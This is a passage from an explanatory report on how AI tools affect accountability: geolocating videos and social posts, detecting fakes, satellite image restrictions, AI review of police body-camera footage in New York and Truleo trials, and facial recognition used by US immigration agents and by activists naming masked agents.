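Anyone who works out where a video comes from also learns where the person filming it stood. Bellingcat found that one of the Minab videos was filmed from just over 2.5 kilometers from the base. A government could use the same method on a protest video filmed from a balcony and then send police to the building.

States can also do more with a rough location estimate. An estimate accurate to within a kilometer is too vague for a journalist trying to prove what happened, but police with phone location records could use it to list the phones that were nearby. A stalker has no such records but often has dozens of photos of the same person, and needs only one with a readable street sign.

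People also reveal their location in writing. In another Anthropic test, models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users and guessed where they lived. The best model's median error was 20 kilometers. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometer of home. Most had named a dormitory, a street or a bar, but 17 revealed their location through clues such as slang, transit lines and local sports teams. Anthropic attributes another 23 mostly to luck.

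Anthropic argues that people have been safe from this kind of search mainly because analysts' time was expensive. Justice Alito made a similar point about following cars. Anthropic now uses software to block attempts to target people. Those blocks don't affect open-weight models, which placed photos within a kilometer almost as often as Opus 5 did. The Decoder reports that GeoVista, a small open-source model, found the right city for 73% of the images in its makers' own test. Strict blocks could leave a human rights group that depends on a commercial model worse off than a security service that runs its own.

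Investigators can leave the exact camera position out of what they publish. They can't protect someone whose video is already on Telegram.

### Genuine footage and fakes

AI has also made it easy to fabricate the evidence that these investigations rely on. Bass Connections' *Digital Visual Archives Team Profile*, from a project at Duke University, lists Venezuela, protests in Iran and the US-Israeli war with Iran as recent subjects of mass-produced synthetic images. Investigators have to sort through these before they can start examining the real ones.

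Fakes also help people who want to deny something real, an effect political scientists call the *liar's dividend*. Once the public knows that AI can produce a convincing video, an official can dismiss a genuine one without proving anything. In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his staff had already indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The subject was trivial, but an official could use the same answer to dismiss a video of a shooting.

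Chatbots are not a reliable way to check whether a picture is real. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven of them to check ten pictures by photojournalists, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that such tools often make mistakes when accuracy matters most, as in protests and wars.

Specialized detectors look for statistical traces that image generators leave behind. An expert quoted in ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* (2026) expects this method to become less reliable as fakes improve, including fake satellite images. Phones now also use software to compose genuine photos, and Opinio Juris (2025) warns that this makes it harder for courts to judge a photo's authenticity. A detector may therefore miss fakes and flag genuine files. If one wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, it would flag 200 of the 10,000 in the Bangladesh archive, and lawyers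 for the police could cite those errors.

The alternative is to prove that a file is genuine from the start. To create a *provenance record*, the camera attaches a cryptographic signature when it takes the picture, and editing software adds a signed note of each change. Anyone can then check the file against the record. But many protesters' phones don't create such a record, and platforms often discard or hide it. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A picture of a staged scene can also carry a valid signature. And if people become suspicious of files without a record, police with approved cameras will have an advantage over bystanders with old phones.

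For now, the best protection against forgery is the cross-checking investigators were already doing. A forger can make one convincing clip of an explosion in minutes, but faking the Minab evidence would have required many clips that showed the buildings, smoke and sun consistently and matched a satellite company's images. In *Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes*, Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott (2024) describe a guide they and their colleagues wrote to help judges assess such material.

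Cross-checking takes time, and experts can still disagree. Columbia Journalism Review describes how several newsrooms and independent groups investigated the same explosion and in some cases contradicted one another. Corrections and apologies followed. Such mistakes make it easier for officials to dismiss later investigations, even sound ones.

### Satellite companies that withhold images

Outsiders rarely own satellites, so they depend on companies and governments for the images they use to check other evidence. After the Minab investigations, two of the largest suppliers, Planet and Vantor, restricted access to images of the Middle East. Planet first held them back for two weeks. In early April it stopped releasing them at the US government's request, according to GIJN. Vantor limited who could use its images of the conflict but denied that the government had asked it to.

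Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the pictures as "tactical leverage", which is a serious concern. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that US officials and members of Congress fear Iran is using commercial images to target American military sites precisely. A short delay would remove part of the danger, since ships and aircraft move. There seems to be less reason to keep a picture of a ruined school secret indefinitely.

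Even a delay in releasing satellite images hinders investigators. NPR published its images on March 4, four days after the strike. Under a two-week hold, it would have had to wait until mid-March, by which time Trump had suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks and Hegseth had dismissed open-source work. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told Storybench that without recent images his team has to qualify its findings more carefully. Older images still help to work out where someone filmed a video, but they can't show what a recent strike hit.

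The US government may not need a law to get satellite image companies to comply with its requests. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who monitors conflicts by satellite, says in Ballinger and Toombs (2026), *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, that the government has influence over the companies because it is their biggest customer. Newsrooms and human rights groups can't match that spending. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has also shown suppliers what can happen if they refuse the government's requests.

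SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. The restoration does not seem to have lasted. On November 30, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were withholding images of the war at Washington's request.

Europe's public satellites are a partial substitute. Anyone can download images from the Sentinel satellites for free, and outsiders also use satellite data for other purposes, such as monitoring fishing fleets and methane leaks. But each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image is about 10 meters across, which is enough to show a flattened block but not a hole in a roof. The images are also subject to some political control. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) found that images of those areas were appearing 24 hours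 late. The EU then confirmed that it restricts some images, according to Libnanews' *Images satellites : l’UE confirme des restrictions* (2026).

The US military has its own satellites, so these restrictions hardly affect what it can see. They limit what Iran can see, which is their stated purpose, but they also hinder anyone trying to check either side's claims. A fake satellite picture is much harder to expose without a recent genuine image to compare it with.

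## Police body cameras: who reviews the footage

Police body cameras film officers at work far more often than bystanders do, but departments keep the recordings and almost nobody watches them. Officers in New York recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023. Vital City's *Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage* reports that the court-appointed monitor, who checks whether the department obeys the Constitution, has a team that can review only a couple thousand videos a year. That is roughly one in 2,000. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* reports that required spot checks at the 14-officer department in Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, cover about 1% of its stored footage.

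Many police departments bought cameras after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Supporters expected officers to behave better if they knew someone might watch the footage, but an officer can be fairly sure that nobody will.

The cost of review no longer explains why the footage goes unwatched. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) mention their work with 1.3 million videos from two California cities, which totaled more than 300,000 hours, or about 14 minutes per video. If New York's videos are equally long, a year of them totals about 1.1 million hours. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could process that footage for about $110,000 at list price, while reviewers paid $50 an hour would cost about $54 million.

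### From speech to a ranked list

AI review of body-camera footage relies mostly on the audio, not the picture. Software transcribes the audio, tries to identify who said what, and scores the transcript for signs of whatever the reviewer wants to find. People then watch the highest-scoring recordings.

Voigt and his co-authors, a team based partly at Stanford University, used this method to look for stops that officers had not reported. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's police were stopping people without reasonable suspicion and engaging in racial profiling. The court ordered reforms and appointed the monitor. The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein (2026), filed the study with the court in April 2026.

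New York law sorts police encounters into four levels. At Levels 1 and 2, an officer asks questions and the person is free to leave. Level 3 is a stop, in which the officer needs reasonable suspicion to detain someone and must file a report. Level 4 is an arrest or a summons. If an officer detains someone but labels the video Level 2, there is usually no stop report for a supervisor to check, and random audits will almost certainly miss the video.

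The researchers needed examples that experts had already judged. They used 1,702 encounters from the spring of 2022, which retired New York judges had classified, and 1,156 that officers had labeled Level 2 and the monitor's team had reviewed between 2022 and 2024. Their main model was not an LLM. It looks for words and phrases of up to three words, gives less weight to those that appear in most transcripts, and adds up a score:

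*s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b*

Each *x* measures how prominent a phrase is in the transcript, and each *w* is a weight that the model learns from the examples. Phrases such as "we stopped you" and "put your hands" push the score up. (The constant *b* sets the starting point.) A second formula turns the score into a probability that the encounter was a stop:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + c)))*

The researchers fitted *a* and *c* to make the probabilities as accurate as possible. About six in ten of the recordings that the model rates at 60% should be stops. A reviewer can then decide how far down the list to go.

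| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Telling correctly documented stops from low-level encounters | 91.0% |
| Telling stops from low-level encounters in all the footage | 81.7% |
| Finding undocumented stops among encounters labeled Level 2 | 72.9% |
| Telling unlawful stops from lawful ones | 71.6% |

The researchers gave the model equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. The model does worst on the two tasks that matter most to an auditor. Stops that officers document properly tend to include phrases such as "the reason" and "free to go", which make them easier to recognize. In undocumented stops, more of the clues seem to come from the person stopped, such as "nothing on me".

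The researchers also tried two small language models, which did no better. They did not test anything like today's leading LLMs, which might follow a conversation better than a program that weighs phrases. They regard their results as a minimum and expect better transcripts and more examples to improve them.

### Undocumented stops in New York

An accuracy of about 73% is useful for deciding which videos to watch, though it would be far too low for accusing an officer. The researchers simulated using the model to choose videos from the 1,156 encounters that the monitor's team had already reviewed, in which the team had found 216 undocumented stops (18.7%). Of the 300 encounters that the model rated most likely to be stops, about 109 (36.3%) were undocumented stops, compared with about 56 expected in a random 300.

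Reviewers could therefore have found half of the undocumented stops by watching only the flagged videos, about a quarter of the total. That would help a team that can watch so few. But nearly two thirds of the flagged videos were false alarms, and the other half of the stops were among the 856 videos with lower scores. Some of these stops probably involved things a transcript can't show, such as several officers surrounding a person.

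The gain across the whole department could be larger or smaller than in the monitor's sample. With millions of videos available, auditors could watch only those with extreme scores, which should raise the hit rate. But the retired judges found a stop in only about 3% of the encounters that officers had labeled Level 1 or 2, so the base-rate problem would be worse across the department.

Voigt and colleagues suggest that the top 3% of New York's roughly 183,000 low-level recordings a month, or 5,490, would nearly all be undocumented stops. That figure seems to be a mistake. The model's top seven recordings in the sample were all stops, but seven is 3% of the sample's 216 stops and only 0.6% of its 1,156 recordings. Applying 0.6% to 183,000 gives about 1,100. Seven cases are also very few to extrapolate from. Even so, 1,100 a month would be a lot, because New York police reported only about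 17,000 stops in all of 2023.

Auditors who use rankings to pick the worst-looking videos still need a random sample to tell whether the department as a whole is improving.

Poor transcripts made the model less accurate. The transcription software got about 31% of words wrong, and the researchers call its attempts to tell speakers apart largely unusable. The main model was right 87.6% of the time on transcripts that people had corrected and 81.2% on the rest. The researchers had hoped to correct most of the transcripts, but they could not agree with the police department on how to keep the sound and video secure, so transcribers had to work inside the police's evidence system. It was so awkward to use that many quit, and only 341 transcripts were finished. In California, where two police departments gave the researchers full access, the researchers analyzed about 200 times as many videos.

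New York's police also review their own stops, but they judge far fewer unlawful than the monitor does. In the second quarter of 2025, supervisors judged 2% of stops, 4% of frisks and 4% of searches unlawful, while the monitor's figures were 9%, 21% and 23%, according to the report Denerstein filed. The gap was wider for the Neighborhood Safety Teams, special units that make many stops on their own initiative. In the spring of 2022, supervisors approved all of the teams' stops under review, but the monitor found only 63% lawful. The department could run the researchers' model itself, but people would still have to judge the flagged videos, and the department's supervisors approve most of what the monitor rejects.

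### "Do you mind if I check?"

The study also examined how officers ask permission to search people. Police can search someone without a warrant if the person freely agrees. The department's guide suggests that officers tell people a search requires their consent, ask whether they understand, and then ask, "May I search you?"

Officers almost never follow this script. The researchers matched 3,695 videos to 1,770 encounters from 2023 in which officers had reported asking for consent, then searched the transcripts for "consent", "search" and "you understand". All three appeared in 3.2% of the encounters, counting words from any speaker. "Search" appeared in 46% and "consent" in 12.7%. Transcription errors account for part of this, since the software picked up "consent" in only four of the six encounters where human transcribers had heard it. Even with a generous allowance for such errors,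 the researchers estimate that nobody said "consent" in at least three quarters of the encounters.

When they want to search, many officers ask if they can "check" (36.7%) or if the person would "mind" (16.8%). "Check" makes a search sound trivial. "Do you mind?" is worse, because a person who answers "no" could be refusing or consenting.

In 2.7% of the encounters, or about 48, someone said "don't consent", "not consent" or "no consent". The software almost always attributed these words to a civilian. Officers recorded about half of those encounters as "consent given". The numbers are small, and some of these people may have changed their minds, but an auditor would want to watch all 48 and could not have found them from the paperwork.

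The model also rated low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people roughly 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than those with everyone else, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as local crime. Encounters with Black people were more often stops in the training data, so the gap might have arisen because the model learned to treat words common among Black New Yorkers as signs of a stop. To test this, the researchers trained another model only on encounters with Black people, and a gap of about 7 points remained.

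The racial gap was largest in undocumented stops, which the model rated 17 points more likely to be unlawful when the person was Hispanic and 22 points more likely when the person was Black. In documented stops, the differences were small and could have been due to chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors. These are a model's estimates rather than judges' rulings, and they can't establish an officer's intent. But if they are roughly right, audits that start from stop reports miss the encounters with the worst disparities.

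Officers also gave Black and Hispanic people about 20% more commands during consent searches. They made "Do you mind" requests in 20.6% of searches of Black people and 15.3% of other searches.

### Trials of Truleo

The New York study tested whether AI can find misconduct, but not whether officers behave better when AI reviews their footage. Evidence on officers' behavior comes from trials of Truleo, commercial software from a Chicago company of the same name. It analyzes body-camera audio, flags events that supervisors choose, such as profanity, interrupting people, using force or muting the camera, and scores officers' professionalism. Supervisors can also clip a good moment and send the officer a compliment, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). About 30 police agencies were using Truleo at the time.

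In its own research, Truleo credits its product with a 36% fall in the use of force in Alameda, California. Independent trials are more informative, because a company has reason to publicize such a figure. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomized trials in two large agencies, the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

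Officers in Aurora had significantly fewer unprofessional interactions, while officers in Richland County had more interactions that were highly professional. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cites a summary by the researchers, which found that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over the last six months of 2023.

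Aurora was under a consent decree, a binding agreement with Colorado's attorney general to reform its police. The city signed it in November 2021, and the City of Aurora's *Our Commitment to Progress* counts 78 mandates. Richland County had no such outside oversight. Perhaps officers who already feel watched concentrate on avoiding trouble, while others respond more to praise. This is a guess, because the researchers randomly assigned officers but not consent decrees, and the two agencies are in different states and differ in many other ways, including what their managers do with the software's reports.

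*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports weaker results from a six-month trial in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. In both departments, officers whose footage went through Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance. The original plan also included the state's Department of Public Safety, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*.

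The use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but those results were fragile when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. They compared at least six outcomes: professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. If Truleo did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level is:

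*1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%*

The result on force is therefore a reason to run a larger trial rather than good evidence that Truleo prevents violence.

Another weakness is that the software being tested also rated the results. Truleo generated the professionalism ratings in Arizona, and the outcomes in the two larger agencies were also rates of low and high professionalism of the kind it measures. An error that affects both groups of officers equally would not create a difference between them. But officers who know what the software detects can raise their scores by giving reasons and not swearing, even if their searches are as unlawful as before.

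It would help to have people score the same footage without knowing which officers Truleo was monitoring. *Artificial intelligence in police research* describes a related test, in which an AI program reviewed videos from an older trial of de-escalation training. Human observers had already coded the videos, and each of the AI's five measures correlated with something they had recorded. This suggests that such software detects real behavior, though measures can correlate without agreeing closely.

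Getting officers to swear at people less still has some value, and the 57% fall in Aurora is large. The trials make it likely that AI review can improve how officers talk, but no one knows whether it also makes them obey the law more often.

### Why police departments canceled

Aurora had stopped using Truleo months before those results came out. The city council had approved a one-year, $250,000 contract in March 2023, after city attorneys said the software would help the police comply with the consent decree more quickly. Art Acevedo, the interim chief who wanted it, had once worked for the company, but he said the discussions had started before he arrived, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*. Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video* reports that the ACLU of Colorado opposed the purchase over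 privacy and surveillance concerns. The city let the contract expire in March 2024, and its reasons are unclear.

Seattle's police department had been trying Truleo since 2021 and renewed it on January 15, 2023, for two years and $400,000. After news stories drew attention to the program, Mike Solan, president of the police union, accused the department of "spying" on officers and breaking its labor agreement. The department canceled the program on February 7. It later cited labor concerns and an apparent lack of interest from the city council, according to Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*. The ACLU of Washington had also raised privacy concerns, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023).

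Two weeks before the cancellation, a body camera recorded the union's vice president, Daniel Auderer, on the phone with Solan, a few hours after a police car had struck and killed 23-year-old Jaahnavi Kandula. Auderer laughed and said she had "limited value". The union says he was joking about how lawyers would try to settle the case. The recording became public months later and caused international outrage. MIT Technology Review credits Truleo with flagging it, but Carter reports that a police employee found it while reviewing recordings for the investigation. Carter's account fits the dates better, since the department had canceled the software long before the recording was found. The co-chair of a police oversight commission called the timing of the cancellation suspicious, but nobody has shown that the call caused it.

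In Vallejo, California, a reforming police chief brought in Truleo in 2021 to analyze body camera footage, and the police union complained that he had not consulted it. He resigned the following year, and his successor ended the contract. A Truleo employee told a civil rights lawyer that the contract ended after the software began to find unprofessional behavior, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023). This claim needs some caution because Truleo had just lost a customer.

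Officers can legitimately complain that software that scores everything they say on a shift is also surveillance by their employer. The head of Vallejo's police union told MIT Technology Review that he isn't against transparency but thinks the department's problems call for better leadership and pay. Anthony Tassone, Truleo's chief executive, argues that his employers on Wall Street monitored all his emails, and that people with guns and the power to take away others' rights should expect the same. His argument is persuasive as long as the public benefits from the monitoring.

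But the public rarely learns what the software finds. Tassone told ProPublica that the vast majority of Truleo's customers, under pressure from unions and managers, won't publish the software's findings. A department can also publish only the findings that suit it. Police in Pullman, Washington, cited a university's analysis of 4,600 hours of their video to claim that officers do not use more force against minority suspects, but gave no details of the study. Some departments also limit what supervisors can do with the footage. Philadelphia's policy bars supervisors from disciplining officers over what they see in spot checks.

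New York's police signed up for their own Truleo trial in October 2023, covering 1,000 of roughly 36,000 officers. Truleo runs on a department's own servers, which avoids the security dispute that hampered the researchers but leaves the department in control of the findings. The New York department has a poor record of acting on problems it already knows about. Its quality reviewers identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024, but supervisors imposed formal discipline in only eight incidents.

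### Forty hours of video in Wisconsin

Defense lawyers have a right to some of the same footage and a strong motive to search it. Jessa Nicholson Goetz, a lawyer in Dane County, Wisconsin, was defending a man against a sexual assault charge that followed a Tinder date in 2021. After a colleague noticed discrepancies in how the lead investigator described using his body camera, Nicholson Goetz asked for the footage. The police delivered 40 hours of it before the trial.

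Watching 40 hours of video takes a lawyer a full work week, and public defenders often have dozens of clients at once. Paying people to transcribe the footage can add tens of thousands of dollars to a case. Nicholson Goetz's team used JusticeText, which transcribes and marks up recordings in minutes. In one transcript, an investigator told an alleged victim that he was trying to "speak vaguely" and didn't want something on record. He later told her he wouldn't put their conversation in his reports.

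In July 2023, the defense asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the police had also mishandled or destroyed evidence, including camera footage from the night in question. The following March, the judge agreed that the investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defense. Nicholson Goetz says the trial would have gone ahead without JusticeText.

The recordings did not prove her client innocent, and the dismissal meant that no jury heard the alleged victim's accusation. It is also one case, which a satisfied customer described to a reporter. Still, it differs from the use of Truleo in Seattle, where managers chose whether to search the footage and could stop when officers complained. In Wisconsin, the police could not cancel the defense's software, and a judge could act on what it found. However, the defense could search only the footage connected to one prosecution. If an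 officer stops someone illegally and then releases them, there is no criminal trial, so there is no defense lawyer to request the video.

### Footage as civic data

*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a law review article that evaluates Truleo, proposes treating body-camera footage as civic data that the public owns. Police would hold the footage on the public's behalf, and elected officials could decide who else may analyze it. The article also calls for independent tests of companies' claims, democratic approval before police adopt such tools, and continuing public input into how they work.

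At present, campaigners can't use Truleo to search old footage for patterns of misconduct. Academics can't combine data from different departments either, because the company keeps each customer's data separate. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told MIT Technology Review that it would be a missed opportunity not to make a working tool available to the public.

Lipton is also worried about privacy. Body cameras record what people say in the street, in their homes and during crises, and most of the people recorded have done nothing wrong. A searchable transcript of the footage would let police look up what anyone had said to an officer. In Seattle, the ACLU of Washington also warned that departments could use the software for purposes other than accountability. Giving outsiders access could let blackmailers and stalkers search the transcripts too.

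Footage can be publicly owned without being publicly released. A court or an independent office could run a model on the footage, publish the rate of undocumented stops in each precinct, and let only vetted reviewers watch the flagged videos. The New York researchers did something similar, analyzing transcripts on their own encrypted computers and sending nothing to outside AI services. The court or office could also log every search, as Flock's license-plate network does, so that others could check for misuse.

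These safeguards would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it. Truleo says it deletes personal details automatically, but LLMs can often identify people from what they have said even when their names are gone. The safeguards also work better for statistics than for individual cases. A reporter investigating one officer needs the actual video, which includes bystanders, so someone would have to blur faces and decide what to withhold.

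Keeping outsiders from viewing the footage does little to protect the privacy of the people in it, since the police can already search it. A law could limit searches to checking officers' conduct, but detectives would press for exceptions whenever a recording might help solve a murder.

More reliable review would also give officers more reason to turn their cameras off. Auderer turned his off at the end of his phone call, when he noticed it was recording.

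## Facial recognition on both sides of US immigration enforcement

Federal immigration agents use a phone app to identify people by scanning their faces. Activists use face-search software to identify masked agents from pictures. Anyone on the street can take these pictures, whereas a police department can withhold its body-camera footage. Both sides use much the same technique, so which side gains more depends mainly on which faces each can search and what each can do with a name.

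### How a face search works

Face-search software reduces each face to a list of numbers, called a *template*, and ranks the faces in a gallery by how close their templates are to the new one. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, with the phone's owner. Searching a gallery of millions takes millions of comparisons, and each has a small chance of producing a wrong match:

*expected wrong matches = N × f*

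*N* is the number of other people in the gallery, and *f* is the chance that any one of them looks similar enough to pass the threshold. If *f* is one in a million, a search of 250 million faces produces about 250 wrong matches. If *f* is one in a billion, the average falls to 0.25 wrong matches per search, but about 22% of searches produce at least one (1 − e^(−0.25)). These values of *f* are illustrations. Real errors are less evenly spread, because relatives and people of the same age and sex are more likely to match.

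A wrong match does little harm if the right record ranks above it. But if the person isn't in the gallery, the top match is always someone else. A strict threshold prevents many of these errors but misses more people who are in the gallery, especially if the new picture is dark, blurred or taken from the side. An evenly lit passport photo in the gallery is also much easier to match than an old snapshot from a party.

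### Mobile Fortify

404 Media revealed the agents' app, Mobile Fortify, in June 2025. A leaked email told ICE officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The app sends a photo of the person's face to a matching service that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs for travelers. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search the government's largest collection of biometric records. The ACLU of Wisconsin lists passport, visa and state driver's license photos among the sources the app connects to. A match brings up biographical details and any deportation order.

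People cannot decline a scan. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and CBP, keeps the photos for 15 years, even if they show US citizens or produce no match. According to a document quoted by the ACLU of Maine, the unmatched photos go into the Automated Targeting System, which supports DHS watch lists. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration says it deletes citizens' airport face scans after 24 hours.

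DHS says the app, Mobile Fortify, helps agents "quickly verify subjects of interest during operations", and that its methods are constitutional. It also says the app uses no material from social media and has a "deliberately high matching threshold", according to NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026). A high threshold would reduce wrong matches, but it protects people only if agents let them go when the app finds no match. Lawyers told NPR that agents had taken clients into custody after the app failed to identify them. Stephen Manning, an Oregon lawyer, represented a farmworker whom agents scanned twice after pulling over a van. He says the app was wrong both times, and the agents detained her.

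Agents had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED. No one can tell from the handful of known mistakes how many of those scans were wrong. People released after a bad match may never learn what the app displayed, and people in detention may have trouble finding a lawyer who could ask.

Agents would make fewer errors if they narrowed the pool of people before scanning, as in any search for rare targets. ICE has a tool for this, Palantir's ELITE app. An agent testified that it works like Google Maps, showing where people who may be deportable probably live. It draws partly on home addresses from Medicaid, the public health insurance program. But some scans seem to be based on appearance alone. Olga Fedorova, a photojournalist who followed agents around Minneapolis, told NPR that everyone she saw them scan appeared to be Hispanic.

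### A similar app for local police

*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed an internal document about a related app, the ICE Task Force Module, which is for local police departments whose officers make immigration arrests on ICE's behalf. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police* (2026) counts more than 1,200 such departments in 32 states, and NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) counts about 1,300.

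The officer scans a face, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records. It then displays either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person, or a code for getting more information from ICE. The officer apparently sees less personal data than a federal agent would, which protects privacy but leaves the officer little basis for judging whether the match is right.

The document gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, so some police may have had the app for months before the public heard of it. CBP had also released a similar app for local police, which 404 Media described in *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*. Reporters have not established how the apps are related.

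DHS told NPR that ICE wants its local partners to have the tools they need to support mass deportation. Officers can't do much to enforce immigration law if they can't tell who is deportable. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project asks whether officers need any suspicion before they scan someone, or can photograph anyone who passes. The document doesn't answer that question, but it acknowledges that officers may scan citizens, which is hard to avoid when they don't know a person's citizenship until after the scan.

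### "We're going to take you home"

Agents have also identified people who were watching them. In March 2026, NPR published accounts from observers, journalists and lawyers, including one from Emily, a Minneapolis woman who had followed an ICE vehicle into a parking lot in late January. Someone in the vehicle photographed her and her car. As she left, the agents pulled up beside her, and one shouted, "Emily, Emily, we're going to take you home!" and read out her address. She was too frightened to go home and waited in a restaurant for hours.

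Another Minneapolis observer, Elle, says agents photographed her and her license plate, and led her back to her house when she followed them. In Portland, Maine, Colleen Fagan filmed agents who appeared to be recording her face and plate. When she asked why, a masked agent said that they had "a nice little database" and that she was now "considered a domestic terrorist".

These accounts are good evidence of intimidation but weaker evidence of facial recognition. Agents called Elle by her wife's name, and the car is registered to her wife, so they had almost certainly looked up the plate. Emily doesn't know how agents found her. DHS refused to explain, saying it does not reveal its methods. In a Minnesota lawsuit, more than 30 people have described similar encounters under oath. The government denies violating the Constitution.

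Todd Lyons, then acting director of ICE, told Congress there was no database of protesters. But in a letter to lawmakers he wrote that ICE collects data on people it suspects of potentially unlawful activity, which could include protesters, according to Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged using facial recognition on protesters. He said the department had found that some people outside a detention center in Newark, New Jersey, had also been at protests in Oregon. It could hardly have known this without keeping some record of who was in Oregon, whatever it calls that record. (China's use of the same technology against protesters goes much further.)

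Being identified can have consequences long after a protest. Three observers sued in July 2026, alleging that DHS had illegally recorded them and revoked their membership in its trusted traveler programs, which speed up border and airport checks. Their complaint rests on privacy law and the First Amendment, according to the Kansas Press Association's *Lawsuit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026). In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026), Kimery uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's data on a person can reach the systems CBP uses to screen travelers. In September, the campaign group Common Cause brought a broader suit over the surveillance of observers.

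Observers had reason to fear violence as well as airport delays. In January, federal officers in Minneapolis killed two of them, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, within 17 days.

### ICE List and the reconstructed face

Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded ICE List in June 2025 to name immigration agents. That year the project said it had identified at least 20 masked agents by using AI to reconstruct their faces. It said this was possible when at least 35% of the face was visible. According to Manríquez's *Reverse Palantir* (2026), the project then compares the reconstructed faces with public databases and social media accounts.

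A reconstructed face contains no new evidence about the agent. The model fills in the covered part with whatever usually appears with similar eyes and foreheads in its training pictures, so two men with similar eyes but different jaws would get much the same jaw. Reconstruction can still help, because most face-search software works better with a whole face. But the software treats the invented jaw as real, so the results may favor people who resemble the reconstruction.

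A larger gallery also produces more false matches. Suppose the visible part of an agent's face would fit one person in 10,000. If volunteers search pictures of 100 million people, about 10,000 of them will fit, and the agent may not be among them. If they could search only 10,000 known ICE employees, about one wrong person would fit. A name from the first search is at best a lead, while a name from the second might be worth checking against where the employee works and what else is visible in the video, such as a tattoo.

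Leaks could supply that smaller gallery, and they have already given ICE List far more names than AI has. By January 2026, ICE List had the names of about 2,000 enforcement personnel. Then a DHS employee, angry about the killing of Good, gave Skinner data on roughly 4,500 people, including 2,000 frontline agents. The site went offline hours after Skinner announced that he would publish the names.

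In October, the website Distributed Denial of Secrets published Icepick, a far larger leak with 41,191 records of DHS employees and contractors. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of the records are for ICE personnel, including its investigations branch. The records give names, job titles, offices, work emails and phone numbers but no photos, so activists would still have to find photos to match with video.

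The leak is also a poor guide to who took part in raids. More than 6,000 of the records belong to Citizenship and Immigration Services, which mostly processes applications. Others are out of date. ICE List says it will add only enforcement personnel it has confirmed, but outsiders can't tell how strictly volunteers follow that rule.

If ICE List names the wrong person, that person may receive threats over an arrest someone else made. ICE has little reason to clear their name by revealing who was behind the mask, and a correction won't reach everyone who copied the page. The victim might have to sue in a foreign country. Libel suits are also less of a threat to a volunteer site abroad than to a newspaper, so in this respect the site is closer to a government agency. The harm is usually smaller than when an agency misidentifies someone, since ICE List can't detain anyone.

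### Safety and accountability

ICE allows its officers to wear masks but apparently does not require it. The government argues that masks keep officers safe. When the Department of Justice sued California over its mask ban, it said officers faced an unprecedented wave of harassment, violence and doxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment). At a hearing in January 2026, a government lawyer said assaults and threats had multiplied. He also cited three women accused of livestreaming as they followed an ICE agent home in Los Angeles, then posting the address, according to CBS News.

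Judge Christina Snyder asked him repeatedly why agents needed masks when they had rarely worn them before 2025. California's lawyer said there was no concrete evidence that agents needed masks to do their jobs, and Snyder later agreed that they could work without them. But that finding doesn't address whether unmasked agents are at risk afterward.

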